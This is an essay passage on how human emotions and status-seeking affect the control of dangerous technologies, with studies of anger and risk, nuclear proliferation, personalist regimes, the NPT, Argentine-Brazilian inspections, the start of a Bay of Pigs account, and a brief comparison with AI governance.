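# Human psychology and institutional design in governing dangerous technologies

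## Psychological tendencies, institutional remedies and how to test them

People who control dangerous technologies, from presidents and generals to laboratory heads and company founders, want to be admired, get frightened and angry, and misread their rivals, like other people. Since 1945 governments, and lately companies, have set up institutions to keep these tendencies from causing disaster, such as two-person rules for nuclear weapons, independent reactor regulators, review boards for risky experiments, and a trust that can appoint a company's directors. Research on whether these arrangements work draws on psychology, political science and the history of a few technologies, chiefly nuclear weapons, nuclear power, pathogen research and advanced AI.

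The biologist Edward O. Wilson gave the best-known statement of the underlying worry. At Harvard's Sanders Theatre on 9 September 2009, a moderator asked him and the geneticist James Watson whether humanity would solve the crises of the next hundred years. Wilson answered yes, "if we are honest and smart". According to Harvard Magazine's *James Watson and Edward O. Wilson*, he then said the real problem is that "we have paleolithic emotions; medieval institutions; and god-like technology".

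The phrase goes back at least three years further, to Wilson's book *The Creation*, published in September 2006 and written as a letter to a Southern pastor about the loss of species. It describes humanity as a mix of "Stone Age emotion, medieval self-image, and godlike technology". The book review *Can Religion and Science Unite to Save Eden?* (2006) quotes the passage at length. By 2009 Wilson had replaced medieval self-image with medieval institutions, and he kept that change in *The Social Conquest of Earth* (2012), which Milan (2013) quotes in *Star Wars civilization*. Wilson also told an interviewer that the institutions he had in mind were "most notably, the churches", according to Hymas (2014), in *A Star Wars civilization with Stone Age emotions*.

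Most of the bodies that license reactors and guard warheads were created in the twentieth century, so Wilson's phrase "medieval institutions", taken literally, fits dangerous technologies badly. His formula is more fairly read as two claims that could be checked against evidence: that evolved emotions distort the control of such technologies, and that existing institutions fail to offset the distortion. Wilson offered no evidence for the second claim, and the remedy he proposed in 2009 was for humanity to understand itself better.

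### Status, fear, anger, pride and power

The claim about emotions has a respectable scientific version. Van Leeuwen and Petersen (2023) argue in *Emotions in Politics* that natural selection shaped human political psychology for small-scale societies, and that mass societies are too recent to have reshaped it. One way to test this is to look for political judgments that would make sense only in a small group. A strong man in such a group could expect to gain from a fight, but his strength has no bearing on whether his country should invade another. Sell and colleagues (2009) nevertheless found that stronger men were more supportive of war. Later samples from Argentina, Denmark and Romania showed the same pattern, though one from Israel did not. These findings are correlations in the opinions of people who hold no command. They support the first half of Wilson's remark, but they don't show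 that it applies to the people in command, at whom it is usually aimed.

Status is a person's or state's rank in the eyes of others, valued in itself and for the deference it brings. People fight over it because, when interests conflict, others give way to whoever ranks higher. In *Beyond Populism*, Petersen, Osmundsen and Bor (2021) distinguish between gaining status by being useful to others and gaining it by coercing them. They found that measures of seeking status through coercion were more closely associated with many extreme forms of political discontent than a measure of populism was. A state has no feelings about its rank, but its leaders and citizens do, so extending the idea to states requires historical evidence on whether those feelings drive national policy.

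The psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner predicted that fear and anger would affect risky choices differently, even though both are unpleasant and intense. Theories that sorted emotions by pleasantness had predicted similar effects. Under Lerner and Keltner's appraisal-tendency framework, each emotion involves a way of interpreting the situation that also influences other judgments. Fear involves a sense of uncertainty and little personal control, while anger involves a sense of certainty and control. *Fear From Afar, Not So Risky After All* attributes their opposite effects on risk-taking to this difference.

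The best-known test, *Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism* (Lerner, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2003), studied a nationally representative sample of 973 Americans aged 13 to 88 after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Fear raised their estimates of risk and made them plan more precautions, while anger did the opposite. This was true both of emotions the researchers induced and of those participants already felt. Men were less pessimistic than women, and differences in emotion accounted for 60 to 80 per cent of that gap. ScienceNOW's *Emotions Sway View of Terrorism Risk* (2003) reported that people who were mainly angry supported tougher policy measures than those who were mainly afraid.

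Anger also has a social function, which van Leeuwen and Petersen describe as bargaining. Each person gives some weight to another's welfare relative to his own. If that weight is 0.25, he will take a benefit worth 1 to himself even when the other person loses nearly 4. People get angry when they discover that someone gives their welfare too little weight, and they threaten harm or withdraw cooperation until he gives it more. Seen this way, an angry leader who threatens a rival is trying to change how the rival will treat him next time, which is a recognisable aim of foreign policy.

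Anger is linked to risk-taking with money as well as in opinions. In *Revisiting the Effects of Anger on Risk-Taking*, Ferrer, Maclay and colleagues (2017) had some participants write about something that had made them angry and watch a matching film clip, while others wrote about an ordinary evening. Everyone then pumped up balloons on a screen, earning five cents a pump. They could bank the money at any point, but a burst balloon paid nothing. In the first experiment, each balloon was equally likely to burst at any of 64 pumps, which participants had to learn from experience. The chance of surviving *k* pumps was therefore (64 − *k*)/64, and the expected earnings were 5*k*(64 − *k*)/64 cents. These peaked at 80 cents with 32 pumps, so participants who stopped much earlier out of caution could expect to earn less.

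In that experiment, which had 106 participants, angry people took more risks than sad or neutral ones, so unpleasant feeling in general was not the cause. A second experiment with 64 people found no overall effect, but anger affected men and women differently. Pooling three experiments, Ferrer and colleagues concluded that anger drives risk-taking more in men than in women, although the men were no angrier than the women. The angry men also earned more than the calm ones. Their anger was unrelated to the task, but the task happened to reward risk-taking, which a missile crisis may not do.

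It is less clear how far to trust the general theory. *The influence of incidental emotions on decision making under risk*, a meta-analysis of 28 experiments, found that different emotions have different effects, but only partly as the appraisal-tendency framework predicts. It also found that neither the financial consequences of the choices nor the presence of other participants changed the effect. The finding about other participants is a slight reason to doubt that a group will cancel out one person's mood.

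In van Leeuwen and Petersen's account, pride guides how people pursue and display achievements that others value, so it supports their status over years as well as in the moment. Shame steers people away from acts that would lower their standing and limits the spread of damaging news. This second effect matters for safety because an accident report is damaging news. The evidence is thinner than for anger. Researchers have studied national pride a good deal, but van Leeuwen and Petersen list pride's influence on political judgment among the subjects that still need research.

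The effect of holding power on judgment is harder to isolate, because people who obtain power usually differed from others beforehand. The bargaining theory of anger predicts that people who can harm others, or withhold benefits from them, should feel entitled to more and take offence sooner. Sell and colleagues found this among men, using physical strength to measure the power to hurt. Stronger men were quicker to anger, felt more entitled and thought aggression more useful. They also reported more success in conflicts, so their confidence may have been partly accurate. Strength is a loose proxy for high office, but if the mechanism carries over, office-holders would tolerate less as their power grew, and it would seem to them that the other side's behaviour had become worse.

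### Why emotion and reason are a poor contrast

Many psychologists reject the idea that emotion is the problem and reason the cure, and van Leeuwen and Petersen call the contrast misleading. They treat emotions as mechanisms that coordinate attention, memory, planning and bodily response around a goal. A person without emotions could not value one outcome over another and would not bother to contest a rule that harmed him. Emotion also supports self-control. Remembering how an earlier mistake felt helps to check an impulse, and imagining a future feeling makes distant consequences weigh more. People are also less easily swayed by fear than the older view supposed. Films in the 1970s and 1980s about the danger of driving without a seat belt had so little effect on viewers' intentions that the risk researcher Paul Slovic argued for requiring seat belts by law instead.

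The opposing case rests on incidental emotion, the psychological term for emotion that spills over from one matter into another. Someone angry about a traffic jam, for example, has learned nothing about terrorism. Fear of a weapon that could kill millions is different because it is about the weapon itself.

Even an emotion that suits a danger can be badly calibrated for it. Van Leeuwen and Petersen describe disgust at possible infection as working on a "better safe than sorry" basis. It errs towards false alarms because missing a real pathogen used to do more harm than avoiding something harmless. This bias is sensible for spoiled meat, but in a nuclear warning centre a false alarm can itself cause the catastrophe, so the old balance of harms no longer holds.

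### Checks, delegation and procedural rules

A check is a rule that lets a second person or body block, delay or reverse a decision. A simple example is the two-person rule, which requires two authorised people to act together before a dangerous step. Checks are meant to counter tendencies that affect one person at a time, such as anger, wounded pride or the overconfidence that may come with power. The second person does not need to be wiser than the first, as long as he is not affected in the same way at the same time.

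Checks typically fail through obedience. If people defer to status, a subordinate whose job is to stop a superior has to resist the superior's authority, and he may instead consent out of habit or because refusing would end his career. The rule then still exists, but nobody enforces it. Checks also cause delay, because a body that can hold up a rash decision can hold up an urgent one too. A commander who expects an attack within minutes has a serious argument against waiting for a second opinion.

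Delegation means handing a decision to a body shielded from the people who would otherwise make it. It is meant to offset public fear, such as the often-cited dread of nuclear power, and status-seeking by politicians who want credit for a quick response. *Fear and Collective Efficacy Under Abstract Risk*, an essay on AI governance, adds a psychological reason for delegation. Kim Witte's extended parallel process model holds that frightened people deal with a danger only if they also believe in a workable response. Otherwise, they manage the fear itself through avoidance or denial. An expert agency gives legislators a response to believe in. The essay points out that Congress did not understand railway engineering but could see unfair prices and unsafe conditions, and it delegated oversight to the Interstate Commerce Commission.

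The same essay counts the regulation of financial derivatives as a failure, in which regulators' authority was limited and deference to industry prevailed. That is close to regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it is meant to control. Insulating an agency from voters does not protect it from the firms that supply its information and hire its former staff. The essay's comparison is suggestive at most, since it covers a few American cases chosen to illustrate a theory. Railways and power stations also caused visible harms and had owners whom officials could find, so delegation may explain only part of the success in regulating them.

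A procedural rule governs how people reach a decision (whom they consult, in what order, with what evidence) but not what they decide. Such rules are the usual remedy for faulty judgment, including hawkish biases, the common errors that make confrontation look better than it is. Requiring someone to argue the other side, or requiring written estimates before discussion, is meant to interrupt the certainty that anger brings. Because leaders give up no authority under these rules, they accept them more readily than checks, but can also evade them easily. A president can decide before holding the required meeting, and the minutes won't show it.

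The weakness of all such rules is that people write them while calm but have to follow them in a different emotional state. Ferrer and colleagues give an example from American stock-car racing. After drivers had climbed out of wrecked cars and walked among speeding ones to confront whoever had hit them, NASCAR banned the practice. Jimmie Johnson, an even-tempered champion who had once done it himself, was unsure whether the ban would stop "a driver that's really upset."

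### Why the evidence is hard to read

NASCAR can test whether a safety measure works because cars crash every season, but nuclear wars are too rare to study this way. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, a run of 81 years. Even if the chance of such use had been 3.6 per cent every year, there would have been about a one in twenty chance of no use in that time, so the record is compatible with anything from almost no danger to a good deal of it. Nor could the record alone show whether a safeguard had cut the yearly risk from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent, since the chance of no use in 81 years would be 44 per cent without the safeguard and 67 per cent with it.

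Researchers therefore study near-misses, which are more common. But the people best placed to record a near-miss are often the ones it would embarrass. A base with forty false alarms on file may be careless, or it may be the only one that records them honestly. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, cites a proposal that AI developers decide in advance which events are reportable. This would improve future records but can't fill gaps in those from the Cold War.

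Comparing leaders with and without a given institution can mislead because of a selection effect, meaning that leaders who adopt the institution already differ from those who do not. A president who sets up a careful advisory system is probably careful himself, so if his decisions turn out well, the cause may be the system or his own caution. Likewise, if a dictator who abolished checks decides badly, the cause may be the lack of checks or the character that led him to abolish them. The most informative cases are those in which an institution outlasted the person who chose it, or in which one leader changed method partway through, but there are few of either.

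Experiments avoid this problem because the researcher decides who gets angry, but they are less realistic. Participants in Ferrer and colleagues' first experiment came from a university pool, were 20 years old on average, and played for a few dollars. Heads of government are older, have come through a long contest for office, and make decisions with staff around them. These differences could weaken or strengthen the effect of anger. Lerner has tested more relevant participants, running experiments with military and national-security experts as well as civilians, according to a radio report carried by SDPB. Researchers can best use laboratory findings to decide what to look for in the historical record, but they need the record itself to determine how much of it was present.

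### From nuclear weapons to AI

Much of the evidence about dangerous technology is nuclear, while much of the current interest in it comes from people worried about AI. Hatz finds the comparison useful even where the technologies differ, because it provides a vocabulary for deterrence and stability, shows that governments once discussed radical proposals, and offers warnings. For example, the Baruch Plan, which the United States proposed to the United Nations in 1946, would have given an international body control of atomic materials. On one reading in Hatz's review, the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it looked like a way to preserve American dominance. A plan that froze one country's lead in AI could be rejected for the same reason. Hatz's favourable verdict should be discounted somewhat, because the review included only works that already draw on nuclear history to make recommendations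 about AI, and writers who thought the comparison useless had little reason to write such works.

The lessons from nuclear weapons that carry over best to software are those about how people behave. Rivalry for status, deference to superiors and the temptation to hide accidents do not depend on the physics of fission, and there is no obvious reason for them to be weaker in a software company than in a missile force. Evidence that subordinates approved a commander's order without questioning it is therefore some evidence of what a company's board might do, although the penalties for refusing differ.

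Nuclear weapons controls transfer poorly to AI. The same differences recur across Hatz's sources. AI is software, it changes quickly, private firms lead its development where states led the bomb's, and no event like Hiroshima has produced agreement about the danger. A warhead is in one place, and its use can be made to require two officers with two keys. A trained model consists of numerical weights that anyone with a copy can copy again, and once a developer has released them, a later refusal cannot undo the release.

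Several authors in the review suggest that computer chips might play the part that uranium plays in nuclear safeguards, because chips are physical objects from a concentrated supply chain. But chips would be harder for inspectors to detect because they give off no radiation, and controlling them does little about model weights already in circulation. Baker, one of the more hopeful authors, argues that verifying an AI treaty could become no harder than the verification problems that arms control has already handled, if governments focus on hardware and develop the methods early.

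## Why some leaders seek nuclear weapons and what restrains them

Most countries that could build nuclear weapons have never built them. In the 1960s the US government and other forecasters expected between 15 and 25 nuclear-armed states by the end of the 1970s, and in the 1970s some expected as many as 35 by the end of the 1980s. Today there are nine. In *The Psychology of Nuclear Proliferation* (2006), the political scientist Jacques Hymans started from these failed forecasts and asked why any states have the bomb, whereas other researchers had mostly asked why so few do.

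### Security, domestic interests and status

In 1996 the political scientist Scott Sagan sorted the usual explanations into three models. In the security model, a state builds the bomb because a rival has it or may attack. In the domestic model, the programme serves groups such as nuclear scientists and military officers, who persuade the government that it needs the bomb. In the third model, leaders and citizens want the weapon as a mark of their nation's standing. Barry O'Neill developed this idea in a 2006 paper, *Nuclear Weapons and National Prestige*. Status depends on what people think others believe, so a nuclear test can raise a country's rank even if other governments are privately unimpressed, as long as each expects the rest to be impressed.

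*When Leaders Matter* (Fuhrmann and Horowitz, 2013) gives examples that fit each model. Japan had less need for its own bomb because it trusted the United States to defend it. In 1969 members of India's Atomic Energy Commission decided to build a small reactor without asking the prime minister, Indira Gandhi. In 1958 Mao Zedong complained to colleagues that other countries would not take China's words seriously until it had the bomb.

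Mao's remark also shows why the motives are hard to separate, since a government that others listen to is probably safer too. The same motive can also be a reason either to build the bomb or to forgo it. During fieldwork in India in 1965, the political scientist Stephen Cohen typed up 34 arguments about the bomb that were circulating among the country's elite, and Hymans reprints a summary. Supporters thought the bomb would raise "national prestige" and deter an attack, while opponents thought that forgoing it would raise prestige and that having it would invite an attack.

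Hymans objects that Sagan's motives are too common to explain something so rare. Most states capable of building the bomb are in regions where nuclear weapons are present, would like more national self-esteem, and contain people who would profit from a programme. If any one of these were enough, Germany, Japan and Sweden would all be nuclear powers. The objection is strong if the three motives are treated as sufficient causes. It is weaker if they are only pressures that leaders weigh, although something else must then explain why some leaders decide to build the bomb.

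### A leader who feels fear and pride together

Hymans argues that going nuclear affects a country's strategy, diplomacy, economy and moral picture of itself, and that nobody can foresee the consequences well enough to weigh them in the ordinary way. Leaders therefore fall back on their own idea of what their nation is. Hymans thinks it matters whether they see the nation as naturally at odds with a particular rival, and whether they see it as at least that rival's equal.

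Hymans calls a leader who holds both beliefs an "oppositional nationalist". Seeing the rival as a natural enemy produces fear, which makes the need for protection urgent. Seeing the nation as the rival's equal or superior produces pride, which makes the leader confident that the nation can build and manage the weapon by itself. A frightened leader who thinks his nation is weak is more likely to look for a powerful ally. A leader who is proud but unafraid may want an advanced nuclear industry without nuclear weapons.

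The combination of fear and pride fits the appraisal-tendency framework described earlier, in which fear comes with a sense of little control and tends to make people cautious. Pride would supply the missing sense of control. In Hymans's account, an oppositional nationalist sees the bomb as an absolute necessity and an expression of what the nation is, rather than drifting into the decision or keeping the bomb as a last resort.

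A theory like this could easily become circular if historians found fear and pride in anyone who built a bomb. Hymans tried to avoid this by coding how leaders compared their nation with others in public speeches, separately from their decisions about weapons. He then studied France, Australia, Argentina and India. Two lists of nuclear weapons programmes, one by Sonali Singh and Christopher Way and the other by Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke, provide a comparison. Way and Weeks (2012) print updated versions of both in *Making it Personal*.

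| Country | Leader who sought the bomb, according to Hymans | Years of pursuit, Singh and Way | Years of programme, Jo and Gartzke |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Pierre Mendès France, 1954 | 1954–59 | 1954–59 |
| Australia | John Gorton, 1968–71 | 1961–73 | None |
| Argentina | None | 1978–90 | None |
| India | Atal Bihari Vajpayee, 1998 | 1964–87 | 1964–87 |

France fits Hymans's theory best. Both lists start the programme in 1954, when Mendès France was prime minister and France was arguing over whether to let West Germany rearm. Charles de Gaulle, the leader most people connect with the French bomb, returned to power only in 1958 and inherited the project. But the programme survived several changes of government between 1954 and 1958, so the scientists and officials who ran it must have mattered too. Sagan's domestic model explains that survival at least as well as Hymans's theory does.

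In Australia, Gorton resisted the Non-Proliferation Treaty and backed a power reactor that could also have supplied plutonium for weapons. His successors shelved the reactor and ratified the treaty. Australia was allied with the United States throughout, so the change of leader explains the reversal better than alliances do. However, Singh and Way think Australia was pursuing weapons seven years before Gorton took office, and Jo and Gartzke think it never had a programme, which makes it harder to attribute the country's nuclear choices to its leaders.

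Hymans uses Argentina as his case of leaders with pride but not much fear. Its military rulers built a secret enrichment plant and refused to join the treaty, but Hymans argues that they saw Brazil as a competitor more than an enemy and wanted nuclear independence without the bomb. Jo and Gartzke's list is consistent with his view. If Singh and Way are right that Argentina pursued weapons from 1978, then what Hymans treats as his best example of restraint is evidence against his argument.

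India is the hardest case for the theory. Vajpayee led a Hindu nationalist party and ordered nuclear tests within two months of becoming prime minister in 1998, much as Hymans would predict. However, India had already exploded what it called a peaceful device in 1974, and both lists date its possession of weapons to 1988. Hymans treats 1998 as the real decision because earlier prime ministers had kept India's position ambiguous. That is defensible, but it makes the theory's fit with India depend heavily on what counts as a decision.

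In *Divining Nuclear Intentions*, Potter and Mukhatzhanova (2008) reviewed Hymans's book and another on the same subject. They ranked both among the best research in the field but noted "a tendency to overinterpret evidence". Fuhrmann and Horowitz pointed out that Hymans's conclusions rest on four countries. They studied 1,322 leaders who held office between 1945 and 2000 and found that, other things being equal, those who had once taken part in a rebellion were 542 per cent more likely to pursue nuclear weapons than those who had not. They suggest that fighting a government makes people value independence, distrust foreign guarantees and accept risk, and that it may be one source of oppositional nationalism. Their data support the idea that the individual leader matters, but they did not measure anyone's fear or pride.

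### What the threat of losing status does to judgment

Hymans had to infer emotions from speeches. The political scientist Jonathan Renshon (2015), in *Losing Face and Sinking Costs*, instead tried to induce one, the fear of losing status, in people with some authority. He recruited 77 people from a Harvard course for senior executives, typically high-ranking civil servants and military officers who might soon be generals or admirals, and compared them with 64 Boston-area adults with similar demographics.

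Renshon randomly assigned each person to write for a few minutes about how they might lose their colleagues' respect, how they might gain it, or what a typical working day was like. Everyone then played the Island Game, starting with half of an island and 100 units of soldiers worth ten cents each. Each turn, they could commit up to 15 units to try to capture more territory, or stop and keep their remaining money. Taking the whole island would win them $200, but the game was set up so that players lost ground every round, and nobody won the prize. A player who committed the maximum each turn would have spent all $10 in seven turns. Renshon used the money each player spent to measure escalation of commitment, which means putting more into a failing course of action instead of accepting the loss.

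The essay about losing status made people feel lower in status and value status more. They also spent more in the game on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. The article's abstract therefore overstates the findings when it reports "strong evidence" that the fear of losing status impedes decision making.

Renshon's clearer result was that, among people whose status he had threatened, those with little power spent more than average and those with a lot of power spent less. Without the threat, power made no detectable difference. He found this pattern with four measures of power, although it was weaker when he compared the officials with the Boston residents. The four measures overlap, so they are not separate confirmations. Renshon assigned the essays at random but could not assign careers that way, so people who rise to manage hundreds of subordinates may have been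 steadier to begin with.

Renshon's later book chapter of the same title adds a second experiment, which uses a hypothetical investment instead of the game. The book's experimental evidence persuaded the political scientist Powers that the effect of a status threat depends partly on personality, but in an H-Diplo roundtable Powers thought Renshon could have looked harder for such differences in his historical cases. Other experiments give less reason to trust office-holders. Incumbent politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel were more prone than other people to escalate when they faced sunk costs.

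The dangerous leader in Hymans's theory thinks his nation is strong, while Renshon's results suggest more concern about a leader who feels weak, for example because he believes his country is in decline. The two findings may apply to different decisions. Hymans's theory explains why a leader starts a weapons programme, while Renshon's Island Game is closer to the decision to keep funding one that is making no progress.

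### Personalist regimes

Neither Hymans nor Renshon examined whether political institutions restrain such leaders. For years, researchers who did found almost no evidence that they do. These researchers usually scored countries on how democratic they were, and democracies were about as likely as dictatorships to seek the bomb. Way and Weeks argued, in a 2012 draft published in 2014, that this comparison was the wrong one because dictatorships differ so much from each other.

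In a personalist regime, one leader dominates the party, the army and the state. In other dictatorships, a ruling party or military junta can block the leader or remove him, as Soviet party officials removed Nikita Khrushchev in 1964. Way and Weeks expected personalist rulers to have stronger reasons to want nuclear weapons and fewer people able to stop them. Such a ruler fears a coup, so he avoids building a competent conventional army. A nuclear programme can deter foreign intervention while giving the new military power to scientists, who are less likely than generals to overthrow him. He may also see the weapon as proof of his greatness. No finance minister or party committee can object to the cost, and he can blame foreign enemies for any sanctions.

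To identify these regimes, Way and Weeks used eight questions from political scientist Barbara Geddes's data on dictatorships, with an update by Joseph Wright for the years after 1999. The questions included whether the leader personally controlled the security forces, whether access to high office depended on his favour, and whether the politburo or its equivalent simply approved his decisions. Stalin's and Mao's regimes counted as personalist, but Khrushchev's did not.

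Their data covered each country in each year from 1946 to 2009, until it acquired nuclear weapons. By Singh and Way's dates, personalist regimes were pursuing the bomb in 7 per cent of their years, and all other regimes in 2.1 per cent. By Jo and Gartzke's dates, the figures were 5.4 and 2.7 per cent.

Way and Weeks then used logistic regression, a method for estimating how several factors together change the odds of a yes-or-no outcome. If *p* is the probability that a country is pursuing weapons in a given year, their basic model was

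log[*p*/(1 − *p*)] = *a* + *b* × personalist + *c* × borders + *d*₁*t* + *d*₂*t*² + *d*₃*t*³

Here "personalist" is 1 or 0, "borders" is the number of neighbouring states, and *t* is the number of years the country has gone without a programme. The three terms in *t* are there because each year in a country's history depends partly on the last. With Singh and Way's dates, the estimate of *b* was 2.42 in the basic model. It fell to 1.60 in a model that added military resources and income per head and left out countries with very small economies. Even the lower estimate means that personalist regimes had about five times the odds of other regimes of pursuing the bomb. If another regime had a 2 per cent chance of having a programme in a particular year, an otherwise similar personalist regime would have about a 9 per cent chance.

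Way and Weeks give two reasons why earlier researchers missed this. The first is that non-personalist dictatorships behaved much like democracies, so grouping them with personalist ones diluted the effect. Their results support this explanation well, since they found no significant difference between democracies and non-personalist dictatorships.

The second reason is that earlier researchers controlled for things that personalist rule may itself cause, such as frequent military disputes. This is like measuring the effect of education on pay while holding occupation constant, which hides the extra pay people earn because education got them a better job. The objection is statistically correct but seems to have mattered less here. When Way and Weeks replaced the number of borders with measures of rivalry or military disputes, the estimated effect of personalist rule rose slightly.

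A slow programme also adds more years to the count than a quick one, so personalist regimes might seem more eager for nuclear weapons only because they are bad at building them. Way and Weeks therefore ran a separate analysis of when programmes began, ignoring how long they lasted. Personalist regimes were about 2.4 to 3.2 times as likely to start one in any given year. These figures are a better guide to what leaders want than the fivefold difference in odds, but they are less certain because they rest on only 17 programme starts in one list and 15 in the other. For the basic model with Singh and Way's dates, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.9 to 6.7, so it just includes 1, which would mean no effect.

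Disputes over dates weaken the association between personalist rule and pursuit of the bomb less than they weaken Hymans's four cases. Singh and Way count Egypt and Libya as having pursued the bomb, while Jo and Gartzke leave them out and include Sweden and Yugoslavia, but the association appears with both lists. It also remains when North Korea, Iran, Iraq or Libya is removed, one at a time.

Security threats are a more serious problem, because a dangerous neighbourhood could both bring strongmen to power and make them want nuclear weapons. The number of borders is a crude measure of danger (South Korea's only land border is with North Korea). The results with rivalries and disputes are reassuring, but those measures do not capture a ruler's fear of being overthrown from abroad. That fear reflects a security threat, and it is also part of Way and Weeks's explanation.

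The selection effect described earlier also applies here, since men who abolish every check on their power might have sought the bomb under any constitution. Way and Weeks partly addressed this by comparing each country only with itself at other times, and the association held. But a country that becomes personalist usually gets a new leader too, so this comparison cannot separate the effect of the missing checks from that of the man who removed them. Fuhrmann and Horowitz's results add to this problem, because Mao was both a former rebel and a personalist ruler.

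The methods that keep a personalist ruler in power can also ruin his weapons programme. Alexander Montgomery and, in later work, Hymans argued that rulers who govern through patronage take longer to build the bomb, if they manage it at all. They put loyal followers in charge of laboratories, reorganise institutions to stop rivals from gaining strength, and frighten people who report bad news, so the scientists cannot work as professionals. In Singh and Way's list, Libya pursued nuclear weapons from 1970 to 2003 without getting them, and North Korea took 26 years to get them, compared with five for Britain and six for France.

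Personalist rule does not always slow a nuclear programme. Stalin's took about four years and Mao's about nine. Way and Weeks stress that one man can dominate a state that still has a capable bureaucracy, as Stalin did. So the delay probably depends on how a dictator treats his scientists. Other governments cannot count on a dictator's incompetence to prevent a bomb, since in North Korea it only delayed one.

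### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The main international restraint is the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which almost every state has joined. It is a form of self-binding, in which a government commits in advance to limit its later choices. Members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, they are entitled to civil nuclear technology, and the nuclear-armed members promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, though the treaty sets no deadline. A member can leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

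Only states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 count as nuclear-weapon states under the treaty. These are the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China, which also hold the five permanent seats on the UN Security Council. Many other governments complain that the treaty gives these five a privileged rank, and after the 1998 tests Indian officials called the system "nuclear apartheid". On Hymans's theory, a proud leader will find it especially hard to sign a treaty that makes his country's lower rank permanent.

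An advantage of the fixed date is that it removes some of the status gained by building a bomb, because no later test can earn a country the legal title. In practice, governments have been less strict. In 2008 the main nuclear exporting countries agreed to let India buy civil nuclear technology, even though it had never joined the treaty and kept its weapons.

Hymans doubts that the treaty explains why so few states have the bomb. He accepts that it helped some countries along a path they were already taking, but notes that many capable states were abstaining before inspections and export controls became a serious factor in the mid-1970s. Most governments did not cheat, even though until the 1990s inspectors visited only the sites that governments had declared. This limit let Iraq hide much of its programme and gave a government that distrusted its neighbours little reason to feel reassured.

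Another of his arguments is weaker. He points out that India and Pakistan, two respectable members of international society, built the bomb anyway. But neither had joined the treaty, so their example shows only that it could not restrain outsiders. Members that secretly pursued weapons included Libya, Iraq and North Korea, all personalist regimes. Self-binding seems to work best where somebody at home can hold the leader to the promise. Way and Weeks cite research by Steven Miller and Sagan that found democracies' commitments to the treaty more durable than those of other states.

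Members meet at regular conferences to review the treaty, and the last three have ended without an agreed document. The 2015 conference failed over a proposed zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East, and the 2022 conference failed over Russia's occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power station. The latest ended in New York on 22 May 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), the conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, did not submit the final draft for adoption because he could see there was no consensus.

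An important obstacle was a sentence saying Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Diplomats told the association that the American delegation insisted on language faulting Iran. Iran refused it and objected to the removal of an earlier passage condemning American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear sites. On the first day, the United States had also objected at length to Iran serving as one of 35 conference vice-presidents. That post is largely ceremonial, so the quarrel over it was mostly about status, although both governments had security interests in the wider dispute.

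Goodman (2026) concluded from the three deadlocks that these conferences should not focus on regional issues (*The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*). The treaty still binds its members even though they failed to agree on a closing document. But Viet called the failure "disastrous for this regime", and the Arms Control Association's *Out of the Ashes* (2026) described the review process as becoming irrelevant. Six months after the conference, Khotcholava (2026) found members still divided over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses (*The fault lines that persist six months on*).

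Iran may present a more serious test by leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. John (2026) reported in *Iran considers exiting Non-Proliferation Treaty* that Iranian lawmakers were trying to speed up a withdrawal bill in September 2026, and that many argued membership would "bring nothing but losses". Tserkovny (2026) reported in the Russian magazine *Profil* that withdrawal bills were registered in parliament by 23 November but not yet adopted. The lawmakers may be angry, but they also have an argument, since Iran accepted inspections and two nuclear-armed states bombed the inspected sites. Many other treaty members reply that the IAEA's board had found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement. If Iran leaves, inspectors will lose their legal basis under the treaty for working in the country, just when other governments most want to know what it is doing.

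### Mutual inspections in Argentina and Brazil

Argentina and Brazil found a way to accept inspection without accepting a lower status. Both had refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty because they considered it discriminatory, and by the 1980s each could enrich uranium at plants that no international inspector visited. After civilian governments replaced the military ones, Argentina's president, Raúl Alfonsín, invited Brazil's president, José Sarney, to his country's enrichment plant in 1987. Sarney returned the invitation the following year.

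In 1991 Argentina and Brazil set up a joint inspection agency, ABACC. Each country's inspectors check the other's sites under the same rules. A further agreement that year brought in the IAEA, which carries out its own inspections alongside ABACC's. Neither country had to submit to a power that kept weapons it denied to others. Each also gained direct knowledge of its rival's programme, which addresses the fear in Hymans's theory without hurting national pride. Argentina joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1995 and Brazil in 1998, when the joint system was already working.

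It is harder to show that ABACC stopped Argentina or Brazil from building a bomb. Singh and Way date the end of both programmes to 1990, a year before the agency existed, and Hymans thinks Argentina never wanted the weapon. The governments that created the agency had largely decided on restraint already, so its good record is partly another selection effect. But ABACC could make each country's decision visible to the other and harder for a later government to reverse in secret.

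Its arrangements have faced some strain since. In 2004 Brazil refused to let IAEA inspectors see all the centrifuges at its Resende enrichment plant, saying it needed to protect commercial secrets, and the two sides took months to agree on a compromise. But neither country has tested a weapon or left the system. The model may be difficult to copy, because Argentina and Brazil had similar capabilities and had not fought each other since the 1850s. Inspectors from India and Pakistan, which already have weapons and have fought several wars, would have a much harder job.

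## The Bay of Pigs and the Cuban missile crisis: changing how a president takes advice

Treaties and inspection agencies can influence a weapons programme over years. In a crisis a leader may have only days, and an institution can do little except affect whom the leader hears from and in what order. The best-known test of whether that helps comes from John F. Kennedy's presidency. In April 1961 he approved a disastrous invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs, and in October 1962 he got Soviet missiles out of Cuba without a war. The usual explanation for the difference is that he had learned to take advice better.

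### How the invasion won approval

In 1960, with President Eisenhower's authority, the CIA began preparing Cuban exiles to overthrow Fidel Castro, and Kennedy inherited the plan. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume X*, a digest of the official records, shows that he discussed it repeatedly with his advisers. A week after his inauguration, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the armed services, warned that the plan "does not assure the accomplishment of the objective". In February they gave a landing near the town of Trinidad a "fair chance of ultimate success", provided that Cubans rallied to the invaders within two days. The officer who chose the word "fair" later said he had meant odds of three to one against.

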